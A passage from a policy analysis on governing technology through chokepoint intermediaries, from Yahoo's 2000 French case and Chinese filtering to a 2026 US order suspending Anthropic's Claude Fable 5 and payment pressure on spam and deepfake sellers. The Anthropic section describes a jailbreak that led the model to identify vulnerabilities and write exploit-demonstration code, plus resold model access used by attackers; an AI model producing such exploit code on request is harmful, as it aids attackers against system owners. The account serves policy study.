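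Vermeer concludes that non-physical assets, such as knowledge and software, are far harder to govern than physical ones. Encryption is the only one of the four cases without physical assets that a state can control, and he treats its history as a warning. The nuclear case also supports his conclusion. States tried to keep bomb designs secret, but a leak could not be undone, and a determined country could repeat the research. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons therefore concentrated on uranium and plutonium, weapons tests, and missiles.

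Four cases chosen for their differences are too few to prove this. Encryption also had low barriers to entry and growing demand from businesses, and either might explain why control failed. Vermeer himself attributes much of the failure to the government no longer agreeing with industry and researchers on what the rules were for. Physical assets are also not enough to guarantee control. In genetic engineering, Chinese regulations did not prevent the 2018 experiment, although a court later sent the scientist to prison for three years. The finding is convincing mainly because the reason for it is obvious. An inspector can count or seize physical objects, and a person whose object is seized no longer has it, whereas a person whose file is seized may still have copies.

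AI belongs on both sides of this division, because the chips are physical and the weights are not. Vermeer writes that AI is "like all these examples, and none of them". He advises policymakers to be wary of any measure that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. He adds that controlling equipment may also fail if people become able to make dangerous models on general-purpose computers.

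### How each side chooses its cases

Almost everyone in this debate favours a precedent that fits the policy they already wanted. In 2023, as Vermeer recounts, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. An open letter that year called for a pause in training the most powerful models, much as biologists had paused some of their experiments in the 1970s. Another letter, published by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, recommended the openness that people associate with the early internet.

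In Brookings' *History’s message about regulating AI*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, used railways and the telegraph as precedents. He argued that American governments had regulated the effects of these technologies, such as fares and worker safety, but not the tracks, wires and switches. He concluded that AI laws should also deal with effects, since "Regulating the technology itself is like regulating the wind". Nuclear technology would have supported the opposite conclusion, because states control its materials directly. His railway example is also weaker than it looks, because in 1893 Congress regulated the equipment itself to protect workers, requiring American railways to fit their trains with air brakes and automatic couplers.

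People who think law works online also choose which cases to cite. Kerr matched Goldsmith and Wu's nine successes with nine failures, and wrote that "The proper narrative depends on where you look". Combining the lists would give a success rate of 50 percent, but only because each has nine items.

The same case can support opposite lessons. Vermeer considers the internet mostly a success for governance, largely because the US government paid for the early research and then left private bodies to develop the standards. Goldsmith and Wu consider it a success for government coercion. The two accounts are compatible because they describe different parts of the internet. Engineers can agree on how computers exchange packets while a court orders a company to stop selling something.

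One partial remedy is to choose the class of cases before looking at their outcomes and include every case that fits, as Flyvbjerg did with roads. That is difficult here because the best-known cases are famous for how they turned out. A more practical test is to ask what decided the outcome in the earlier case and whether AI has the same feature. Yahoo gave in to a French court because it had assets in France that the court could seize. Its case is a good precedent for regulating an AI company with assets in the regulating country, but a poor one for regulating somebody who runs a downloaded model at home.

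## Companies that run the service: from web portals to hosted AI models

Assets in France gave a French court power over Yahoo, but whether pressure on a company also changes what its users do depends on several other things. An intermediary is a chokepoint for an activity if it meets four conditions:

1. Few companies provide the service, so the state has few to supervise.
2. The state can compel them, because they have staff, money or equipment within its enforcement reach.
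3. Users can't easily switch to somebody whom the state can't compel.
4. The companies can detect the conduct that the state wants to prevent, and can stop it without shutting down everything else.

A service can be irreplaceable and still be of little help in enforcing most laws. For example, very few organisations run the root of the domain name system, and nearly every website depends on it. In 1998 the threat of a lawsuit was enough to make Jon Postel give back control of it. The US government then had what Kerr called "unquestioned control", until it gave up its formal role in 2016. But the root is only a list of the machines responsible for endings such as .com and .fr. Its operators can't see what anyone buys or reads, and they could take an illegal auction offline only by cutting off every other site with the same ending.

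### Yahoo and its French visitors

In April 2000 LICRA, a French group that campaigns against racism and antisemitism, wrote to Yahoo's headquarters in California. It complained that the company's auction site offered hundreds of Nazi objects every day, which is an offence if people in France can see them. The letter gave Yahoo eight days to stop, but LICRA sued in Paris after five, according to *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme* (2006), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. A French union of Jewish students joined the suit.

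Yahoo's French subsidiary ran a separate site that followed French law, but anyone in France could type yahoo.com and reach the American one. In May the judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, ordered Yahoo to make the auctions inaccessible from France. Yahoo replied that it had no technical way to block only French visitors, so the judge asked three experts whether that was true.

The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) reproduces the experts' figures. The French association of internet providers told them that 20.57 percent of connections came through members whose addresses did not look French, leaving 79.43 percent that did. A survey had found that the association's members served 87 percent of people who connected from home. Multiplying 0.7943 by 0.87 gives about 0.69, which is presumably how the experts reached their estimate that Yahoo could recognise about 70 percent of French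 visitors. Many of the remaining visitors used AOL, whose French customers appeared from their addresses to be in Virginia.

Two of the experts, Ben Laurie and François Wallon, proposed that Yahoo ask visitors with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality. They thought this would raise the success rate to nearly 90 percent. The third, Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, objected that people could lie, that many would consider the question an invasion of privacy, and that users all over the world would have to answer it because of one French court.

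Judge Gomez did not accept that any of this was beyond Yahoo. The company already showed advertisements in French to people who opened its American auction site from France, so it could evidently recognise them. It could also check the delivery address before an item was shipped. It already refused to auction human organs, drugs, cigarettes and live animals, so a ban on Nazi objects would cost it very little. On 20 November he gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about €15,000) for each day of delay.

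Yahoo did not appeal. In December it asked an American court to declare the French orders unenforceable in the United States, and early in 2001 it banned items that glorify hate groups from its auctions worldwide. Goldsmith and Wu treat the ban as a response to the threat against Yahoo's French assets. Yahoo told the American courts that it had adopted the policy for independent reasons, which is hard to accept in full given the timing. Still, this is the best-known example of a state compelling a web company, and it rests on an inference about the company's motives.

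The American trial judge held that the constitutional protection of free speech barred enforcement in the United States. In 2006 the appeals court ordered the case dismissed without settling that question. Six of its eleven judges favored dismissal, three because they thought the dispute was not ready for decision and three because they thought the court had no power over the French groups. By then the French court had not imposed a penalty. LICRA and the students said they would not seek one while Yahoo kept to its new policy. The trial judge had found a copy of *Mein Kampf* and stamps bearing swastikas still on sale, so the groups were evidently willing to accept compliance well below 100 percent.

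Yahoo could easily detect most of the goods because sellers put the word "Nazi" in their descriptions to attract buyers. But Yahoo was not hard to replace. A French collector could look for another auction site, so the order changed what Yahoo offered without giving France control of the trade.

Yahoo's ban applied to users everywhere, as CompuServe's had in 1995. Better location detection later made such worldwide bans less necessary. In 2000 the experts expected 70 percent accuracy, and by 2006 Goldsmith and Wu reported 99 percent for the best services, though those services still couldn't locate AOL's customers. A company that knows where its visitors are can follow French law in France and American law in the United States. This answers much of the complaint that one country's rules affect people in other countries, and it removes companies' best excuse for disobeying.

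### HavenCo's attempt to avoid every state

HavenCo tried to put web hosting beyond the reach of any government by renting out servers on the Sealand platform. Its American founders moved there in 2000 to create a refuge for unpopular speech, according to *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012). Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it a principality.

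Kerr's summary of Goldsmith and Wu partly attributes HavenCo's failure to other companies' refusal to cooperate with businesses based on Sealand. HavenCo also fell out with Sealand itself. Within two years one founder, Ryan Lackey, claimed that Sealand had "nationalized" the business and locked him out, according to *Sealand havenco doomed data haven history*. By 2006 Sealand's hosting had moved to a data centre in London.

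Grimmelmann wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part V* (2011) that HavenCo had taken "law itself a bit too much for granted". HavenCo rented its space on Sealand, which had no dependable court to make the landlord keep the agreement. eBay stayed out of Russia for much the same reason. But Grimmelmann also thought HavenCo had so many problems that its failure was "overdetermined", so its failure is weak evidence that every data haven must fail. Criminal hackers in Russia had a much better haven, because Russia is a large country with its own banks and networks, and it left them alone.

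### Filtering in China

China's government controls the internet largely through two kinds of company. A few state-controlled carriers run the connections to the rest of the world and block banned addresses and domain names, including those of foreign sites that would ignore a Chinese order. Domestic websites screen what users post and delete forbidden material, and they can catch a single sentence that a carrier would miss. The police sometimes arrest the person who wrote it. American companies, including Cisco, supplied some of the technology.

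People in China can get past the carriers' filters with a virtual private network (VPN), the same kind of relay that hides a user's location. In a 2019 paper in the *American Economic Review*, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested how much the filters themselves kept people off the uncensored internet. They followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave a randomly chosen group free uncensored access, which removed most of the cost and trouble of getting past the filters.

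Nearly half of the students who received the offer never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Chen and Yang also temporarily gave some students quizzes with rewards to encourage them to read foreign news, and these students kept reading it after the rewards ended. They learned more about events that the government censored, and became more critical of the government and more pessimistic about the Chinese economy. They passed only a little of what they learned to their roommates.

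The experiment is strong evidence that a filter can work even when many people could evade it. But it doesn't show that friction alone kept students from foreign news, because most still didn't read it after the friction was removed. A small obstacle is enough when people have little wish to get past it, and censorship may have caused the students' lack of interest, since they had seldom seen what was blocked. The experiment also covered only students in one city. People who badly want something, such as a foreign game or a banned drug, may behave differently.

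The change in the students who did read foreign news also gives some idea of the harm censorship does. They kept reading without being paid, which suggests that they valued information their government had kept from them. Even a mild filter can do this kind of harm. If it mainly affects people who never learn that something is missing, few of them will complain, and a government can mistake the lack of complaints for consent.

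### Age checks in Australia and the United Kingdom

Democracies have put duties on platforms instead of copying China's filtering, and their newest laws require companies to find out how old their users are. Australia's rule against social media accounts for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025. A platform that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent these accounts can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. The rule does not penalise children or parents.

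In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that the companies obeyed on a large scale, but it doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media. Australia has only about 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15, so many of them must have had several accounts, and some accounts were probably dormant. Some teenagers told reporters they had fooled the software that estimates age from a face. Others could borrow an older person's account, use a VPN to appear to be abroad, or move to an app that the rule doesn't cover.

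In the United Kingdom, websites that carry pornography have had to check visitors' ages since 25 July 2025. The regulator, Ofcom, reported that the number of people using VPNs each day rose from about 650,000 before the deadline to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to around 900,000 by November. Even at the peak, the extra users were only about 1 percent of the population. Many were probably adults who didn't want to give a pornography site their identity documents, and adults avoiding the checks doesn't defeat a law meant to protect children.

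Most of the large pornography sites introduced checks, but 4chan, an American message board, did not answer Ofcom's requests for information. It sued Ofcom in an American court, and when Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025 for not answering the requests, it refused to pay. Ofcom can still ask a British court to make internet providers block the site. Goldsmith said Singapore could use the same kind of block against a bookseller in Seattle.

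If these laws aim to keep most children from coming across harmful material by accident, moderate obstacles may be enough, though determined 15-year-olds will get through. The laws also burden adults, because a site can't identify children without checking everyone, and each check gives somebody a record that could leak.

### Whether a hosted model is a chokepoint

Providers of hosted AI models meet the four conditions fairly well. About a dozen of them account for nearly all use of the leading models, and the largest American ones have their headquarters, staff and investors within the reach of American law. A provider also sees more than Yahoo did, because it receives every prompt before its model answers. Yahoo didn't review what sellers posted before it appeared.

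Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, used this position when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, which helps both people who repair systems and people who attack them. Anthropic therefore ran classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests, and sent flagged requests to a weaker model. The Next Web's *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the company also kept all customer data from the model for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse, overriding contracts that had promised some customers no retention. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

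It is less clear how hard the providers are to replace. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, cites a finding that the best closed model led the best open one by only 3.3 percent on a popular ranking. Users who can accept a slightly weaker model have many more choices than those who need the very best one.

### The order of 12 June

Three days after the release, at 5:21 pm in Washington, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, wherever that person was. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. According to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, Anthropic had disabled both models for all users worldwide by midnight.

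The government acted after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) describes the government's account of what followed, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

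Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs an export licence. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. The department had used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for Lutnick's letter. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also allows the department to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

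Neither ground fits the order well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter also applied to Canadians and Britons. It's also doubtful that using a hosted model is an export. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the weights or the source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

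The government could reply that access to a model slowly transfers the technology, because foreign companies can extract the model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, a process called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules don't count showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. He considered the legal framework plausible on its face because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might qualify. That reasoning would support a control on dangerous answers better than a ban on all foreign use.

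Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The department withdrew the order a week later.

### Why everyone lost access

The order applied to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Location detection would not have helped much. An internet address may indicate that someone is in Chicago, but not whether they are American, and an American in Paris was still entitled to use the model. The experts in the Yahoo case had suggested asking people to declare their nationality and had accepted that about one in ten French visitors would be missed, but a licence requirement made no allowance for such errors.

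Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that many companies had built the models into their own tools, which send requests automatically. Anthropic could see that a request came from a customer's software, but not which of the customer's employees was behind it. It might have made customers verify their staff if it had had months to prepare, but it had only 90 minutes, so the only safe course was to turn the models off.

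### What Anthropic and others objected to

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor, known flaws, and that recalling models for such reasons would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Anthropic also objected to the procedure, as the letter had given no details of the danger. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

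Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that all of them could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including Anthropic's own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the shutdown took very little away from attackers. Sacks had described the jailbreak as enabling a cyber weapon to operate, but the government published no evidence for that. Still, Anthropic's tests don't rule out a worse jailbreak that nobody had reported yet, and The Next Web noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a partial jailbreak within hours.

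Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticised the administration for using "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had" only ten days after setting up its voluntary scheme for reviewing models. CEPA, a Washington think tank, pointed out that American and British officials had both examined Fable 5 before its launch. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quoted Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who found it absurd that an administration that favoured selling advanced chips to China would bar Britons from using an American model. But Peter Girnus, a security researcher, told Anthropic that it had invited such treatment by advertising its product as dangerous.

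The R Street Institute argued more generally that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because inspectors can track goods by serial number but not software. That is a fair point about software that people can copy, but Fable 5 stayed on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Inspectors had no copies to track, and one company could end all use of the model in an evening.

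### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use it again. The partners included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. Under a third letter on 30 June, a licence was "no longer required" for either model (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

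The company had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. It promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for government testing. It described these commitments as partly a continuation of existing work, but it made them shortly before a planned public share sale, at the end of a dispute in which the government had shown that it could turn off the company's best products.

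### The two cases step by step

| Step | Yahoo, 2000–2001 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the order | A judge, after public hearings | A cabinet secretary, in a private letter |
| Why the state had power over the company | Yahoo had a subsidiary and assets in France | Anthropic is an American company |
| Whom the company had to exclude | People in France | Foreign nationals anywhere |
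| How well it could identify them | About 70 percent by address, nearly 90 percent with a declaration | No reliable method |
| Time to comply | Three months | About 90 minutes |
| What the company did | Changed its auction rules worldwide, for reasons it called independent | Disabled both models worldwide |
| What got through | Some Nazi-era items remained on sale | Nothing through Anthropic, but other models could do the same tasks |
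| How it ended | No penalty by 2006, though the orders still stood | The government withdrew the order after 18 days |

In both cases, a company couldn't separate one group of users from the rest, so it applied a national rule worldwide. But the American order was much easier to carry out completely, because Anthropic only had to disable two models under its own control, while Yahoo had to recognise each forbidden item among all those listed by thousands of sellers. A hosted model has an obvious centre, unlike the internet that forecasters pictured in the 1990s.

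The shutdown is weaker evidence that a state can govern *how* people use a hosted model. Anthropic complied fully only by denying the service to everyone, including the hospitals, banks and security teams that the government wanted to protect. To let people keep using a model safely, a government has to rely on classifiers and identity checks, which make mistakes. An order that is easy to obey for 18 days might also be much harder to obey for years, as customers and investors leave.

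### Resold access

A provider can refuse a customer only if it knows who the customer is. People whom a provider has banned, or who live in a country it doesn't serve, can buy access from someone with an acceptable account. The provider then sees requests that seem to come from an ordinary business. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents, CyberScoop reported. The centre said the attackers relied on cheap open models or on illicitly resold model access.

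Resale is the counterpart of the VPN, but it leaves the user more exposed. A VPN hides a reader's location from a website whose operator may not check further. A reseller's customers still have to send every request to the provider, which can search for suspicious patterns and close the account. This makes resold access less reliable and more expensive. Like other kinds of friction, that should deter most casual misuse, but it will do less against criminals who expect to make more from an attack than they pay for access, and who can buy another account when they lose one.

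The centre also judged that the attacks were faster and cheaper than earlier ones but not a new type of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. If that remains true, society can tolerate some resale. Resale would be much harder to tolerate if a single account could help someone build a weapon that could kill many people.

### Power that belongs mainly to one state

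Governments can put the same kind of pressure on foreign AI providers as France put on Yahoo, and the EU's AI Act relies on it. But a provider's own government has much more power to shut down a model than a foreign government has to make the provider change it or keep offering it. European customers lost access to Fable 5 with what CEPS called "absolutely no European say at all". The EU's cybersecurity agency had already spent weeks asking a private American company for access to an earlier version of Mythos.

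The position reverses when the provider is Chinese. Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours of its launch in 2025 but could do nothing about copies of the model's weights. Europe has the world's most detailed AI law, but it can control little about most leading models beyond their sale in its own market.

Using this power may also weaken it. An intermediary is a chokepoint only while its users find it hard to replace, and a government that cuts them off without warning gives them a reason to look for alternatives. Lawfare reported that companies outside the United States responded to the shutdown by advertising their independence from American policy. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, promoted a model that offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and even the American defence contractor Palantir recommended open-weight models to customers who wanted to control their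 own fate. Some of this was opportunistic marketing, and customers who need the best model may have no alternative.

### An order without a standard

The letter of 12 June contained no test that Anthropic could have met in advance, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. That would be troubling in any industry, and an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the government made it worse. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic was challenging in court. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the export order. None of this proves that the order was a punishment, but without a published standard nobody outside the government could tell whether it was.

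At a congressional hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. He insisted that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

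Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary scheme. Another developer had already launched its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, on the day Mythos 5 partly returned. Such a threat can make companies obey a rule that no legislature has passed. The French judge had at least heard Yahoo's objections, taken expert advice and published his reasons before he set a deadline.

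## Payment networks

A state that cannot reach a foreign seller may still be able to stop customers from paying that seller, as Goldsmith pointed out in 1998. Most Western shoppers' cards run on two American networks, Visa and Mastercard. A network normally receives only the seller's identity, the amount, and the type of business, so it needs another way to find out what the customer bought.

### How a card payment works

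*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains that a card payment involves at least five parties: the buyer, the bank that issued the buyer's card, the seller, the seller's bank and the card network. The seller sends the card number and the price to its own bank. That bank sends a request through the network to the buyer's bank, which looks for signs of fraud, checks that the buyer has the money, and approves or refuses the payment. If it approves, it sets the money aside and usually transfers it to the seller's bank within about a day. Many banks hire a payment processor to handle these messages.

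If a buyer disputes a charge months after a sale and the seller has vanished, the seller's bank has to refund the money. Banks are therefore wary of sellers in risky trades. An ordinary shop might pay less than 2 percent of each sale in fees, while a high-risk seller might pay 10 percent or more. The bank also commonly withholds 10 percent of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months. A business that takes $1 million a month could have $600,000 withheld, and could lose all of it if the bank closed the account over a crime.

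To take cards, a seller needs a merchant account with a bank. Replacing a lost account takes days or weeks because the new bank, and often a processor and the card network, must check the seller first, whereas a seller who loses a domain name can register another in minutes for a few dollars.

### Tracing spam to three banks

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) looked for a stage of the spam business that spammers could not easily replace. The researchers collected nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010, grouped the linked sites by the business behind them, and bought pills, fake luxury goods and pirated software. The bank that had issued their cards then helped them identify which banks had received the money.

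One advertisement for Viagra came from a network of hijacked computers. A Russian company had registered the shop's domain name, a machine in Brazil served its pages, and the payment page was in Turkey. The money went to Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai in India.

The team obtained bank details for 76 purchases, which had gone through only 13 banks. After weighting the businesses by how much spam advertised them, it found that three banks handled payments for more than 95 percent of the goods. For this estimate, the team assumed that all the sites of one business used the same bank, which held in the test purchases with two exceptions. A single Russian company had also registered almost 40 percent of the advertised domains, but spammers could easily buy names elsewhere, while banks were much harder to replace. The team kept ordering for another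 four months and found that many sellers had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the list.

Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that closing these banks would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. The finding has little bearing on phishing, since a thief who steals a password doesn't need a merchant account.

Levchenko and colleagues thought that pressure on the foreign banks would be slow, partly because the sales might be legal in those banks' countries. They suggested that American banks refuse certain kinds of card payment to a list of banks known to serve spammers. Investigators could update the list with a few test purchases, faster than a seller could open a new account.

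### What happened when banks closed the accounts

Card companies and brand owners soon tried something similar, with encouragement from the White House. Without going to court, a brand owner could buy a counterfeit from a website and report the sale to the card network, which would identify the seller's bank and tell it to act or face a fine.

Over two years, McCoy and colleagues followed 40 businesses that sold pills or pirated software, and completed 429 orders with them. When a merchant account went out of use, they recorded what happened the next time they ordered from the same business.

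| Next purchase | After a complaint (48 accounts) | Without a complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| Went through a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 21% | 18% |

Complaints seem to have forced many sellers to change banks, but sellers who drew a complaint were barely more likely to stop taking cards altogether than those who didn't. Changing banks was still expensive, because the old bank could be holding more than $1 million of a seller's money.

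The effect was stronger on pirated software, where six of the 16 accounts that drew complaints led to no further successful purchase. The numbers are small, but messages among the sellers support the finding. One seller wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's term for pirated software, and a week later he reported that every programme selling it had closed. One large software company had pursued all the sellers and complained again whenever one of them found a new bank. Pill sellers faced less consistent pressure, and more of them stayed in business.

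The survivors adapted in ways that lost them customers or increased their risks. Some demanded photo identification to keep out investigators, and one marketer said that only about 10 percent of his orders now went through. Two software sellers kept their banks by dropping the products of the company that had complained. Others disguised their sales. One software seller took payments through a Spanish car rental agency. The share of pill purchases carrying the wrong business category rose from about 10 percent in 2010 to close to 70 percent by the end of the study, with some pills passing as cosmetics or groceries.

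Payment pressure also limited another illegal trade, services that knock websites offline for a fee, according to *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016).

### The gambling payments law of 2006

Congress had already used banks against online gambling. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 made it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept most kinds of payment for bets that other laws prohibited, but it did not punish gamblers. It also required regulators to make banks and card networks identify and block such payments. Card networks already gave gambling its own category code, so a bank could refuse a payment without knowing anything about the bet.

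PartyGaming, a poker company listed in London, stopped taking American customers when President Bush signed the act that October. Its shares had already lost more than half their value in a day. But privately owned rivals, including PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, stayed and took over much of the market. In April 2011 federal prosecutors charged people who ran these sites with disguising players' payments as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls from invented shops. PokerStars and Full Tilt then stopped offering real-money games to Americans.

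The payments law drove out publicly traded companies, but it took criminal charges to remove the others. It also affected lawful gambling. After New Jersey licensed online casinos in 2013, many banks kept refusing card payments to them because the category code did not distinguish licensed casinos from illegal ones.

### How much cryptocurrency changed

Cryptocurrency lets a buyer pay a seller without a bank or a card network. Silk Road, an online market best known for illegal drugs, took payment in Bitcoin. *Traveling the Silk Road* (Christin, 2012) examined more than 24,400 items on sale there. American agents arrested the market's operator and shut it down in 2013, but similar markets replaced it. Criminals who lock victims' files for ransom also collect in cryptocurrency. Chainalysis, a company that traces such payments, estimated that they took about $1.1 billion in 2023.

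Drug buyers and ransom victims have strong reasons to learn an unfamiliar way of paying, but people buying cheap software have much less reason. McCoy and colleagues reported that pirates who turned to Bitcoin or PayPal after losing card payments had not succeeded. Cryptocurrency was far less familiar in 2012 than it is now, so their finding is weak evidence about the present. An AI company's experience in 2025 is a more recent test.

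### Civitai and its card processor

Civitai is a website where people share models that generate images. It also sells credits, called Buzz, that let visitors generate images on the site. According to Civitai (2025), payment processors told the company in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. Civitai tightened its rules in April, but its *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) announced that its processor was leaving anyway. The processor left on 22 May, a day early. In May, Civitai also banned models designed to imitate real people, citing both payment pressure and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

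The company tried gift cards and cryptocurrency in place of card payments. The number of people buying Buzz still fell 53 percent, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. The new content rules may have driven some buyers away, so the loss of card payments was probably not the only cause. But cryptocurrency seems to have been a poor substitute for cards, even for customers comfortable with AI tools.

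In October 2025 Civitai opened a separate site that takes cards and allows no sexual content. The original site kept generating sexual images for people who paid in other ways. The processors had therefore made such images harder to buy without stopping Civitai from selling them.

The ban on models of real people also came too late to recover the copies users had already downloaded. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had reposted more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. That was roughly 15 percent of the 33,804 models of real people that *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) had counted on Civitai before the ban. An unknown number of others remained on private computers.

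*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) describes a "sudden mass migration" of harmful image models to an archive called CivArchive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. "Migration" may be the wrong word, because users seem to have been making backups. CivArchive lists copies of models that also exist elsewhere, and the number of new harmful models on Civitai hardly changed, falling from 451 in April to 446 in May.

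Whether this counts as success depends on how much compliance the goal requires. If the aim is to make fake sexual images of real people less common, removing the best-known source probably helps, but it does not protect a woman whose former partner already has a model that generates images of her.

### Apps that make fake nude images

In August 2025, 47 attorneys general sent letters to technology and payment companies about sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people made with AI (National Association of Attorneys General, *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms*, 2025). They wanted payment companies to identify and stop serving sellers of tools for making these images. Five of the six payment companies did not immediately respond to Payments Dive's request for comment. In May 2026, the campaign group UltraViolet (2026) urged the attorneys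 general to follow their letters with legal action, particularly against Apple and Google, which offer apps that make these images in their stores.

Apple has since banned apps that make intimate images of people without their consent, according to CaraComp's *Deepfake Protection* (2026), and has forbidden developers from hiding harmful features during app review. The need for the second rule was evident in November, when *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026) reported on tools that posed as pet portrait, language or fitness services. Pill sellers had used a similar trick when they told banks they sold groceries. A determined reviewer can catch hidden features by testing the app, but has to keep testing because a developer can switch them on later.

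### Free downloads and rented computers

Pressure from payment companies cannot stop someone from running a free model at home, because no payment is involved. About 95 percent of the harmful image models that Wang and colleagues found were small add-ons to larger models, many of which an ordinary gaming computer can run.

Other people use these models through paid services, which payment companies can refuse to serve. Wang and colleagues found two companies that ran 3,930 of the harmful models for customers over the internet. Either could lose its merchant account, as Civitai did. The same pressure could work on a small company that rents out the chips needed for a large text model.

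But a card network could do little by itself about what people run on rented machines, since a payment for computing time looks the same whatever the customer runs. The cloud company would have to watch for misuse or check who its customers were. Card networks would also be reluctant to cut off Amazon or Microsoft, and large AI developers can pay their cloud bills by bank transfer.

The method works best against businesses that need many casual customers. It would be much less effective against a small group planning an attack with a downloaded model, because the group has nothing to sell and may need to buy very little.

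### WikiLeaks and the charge of censorship

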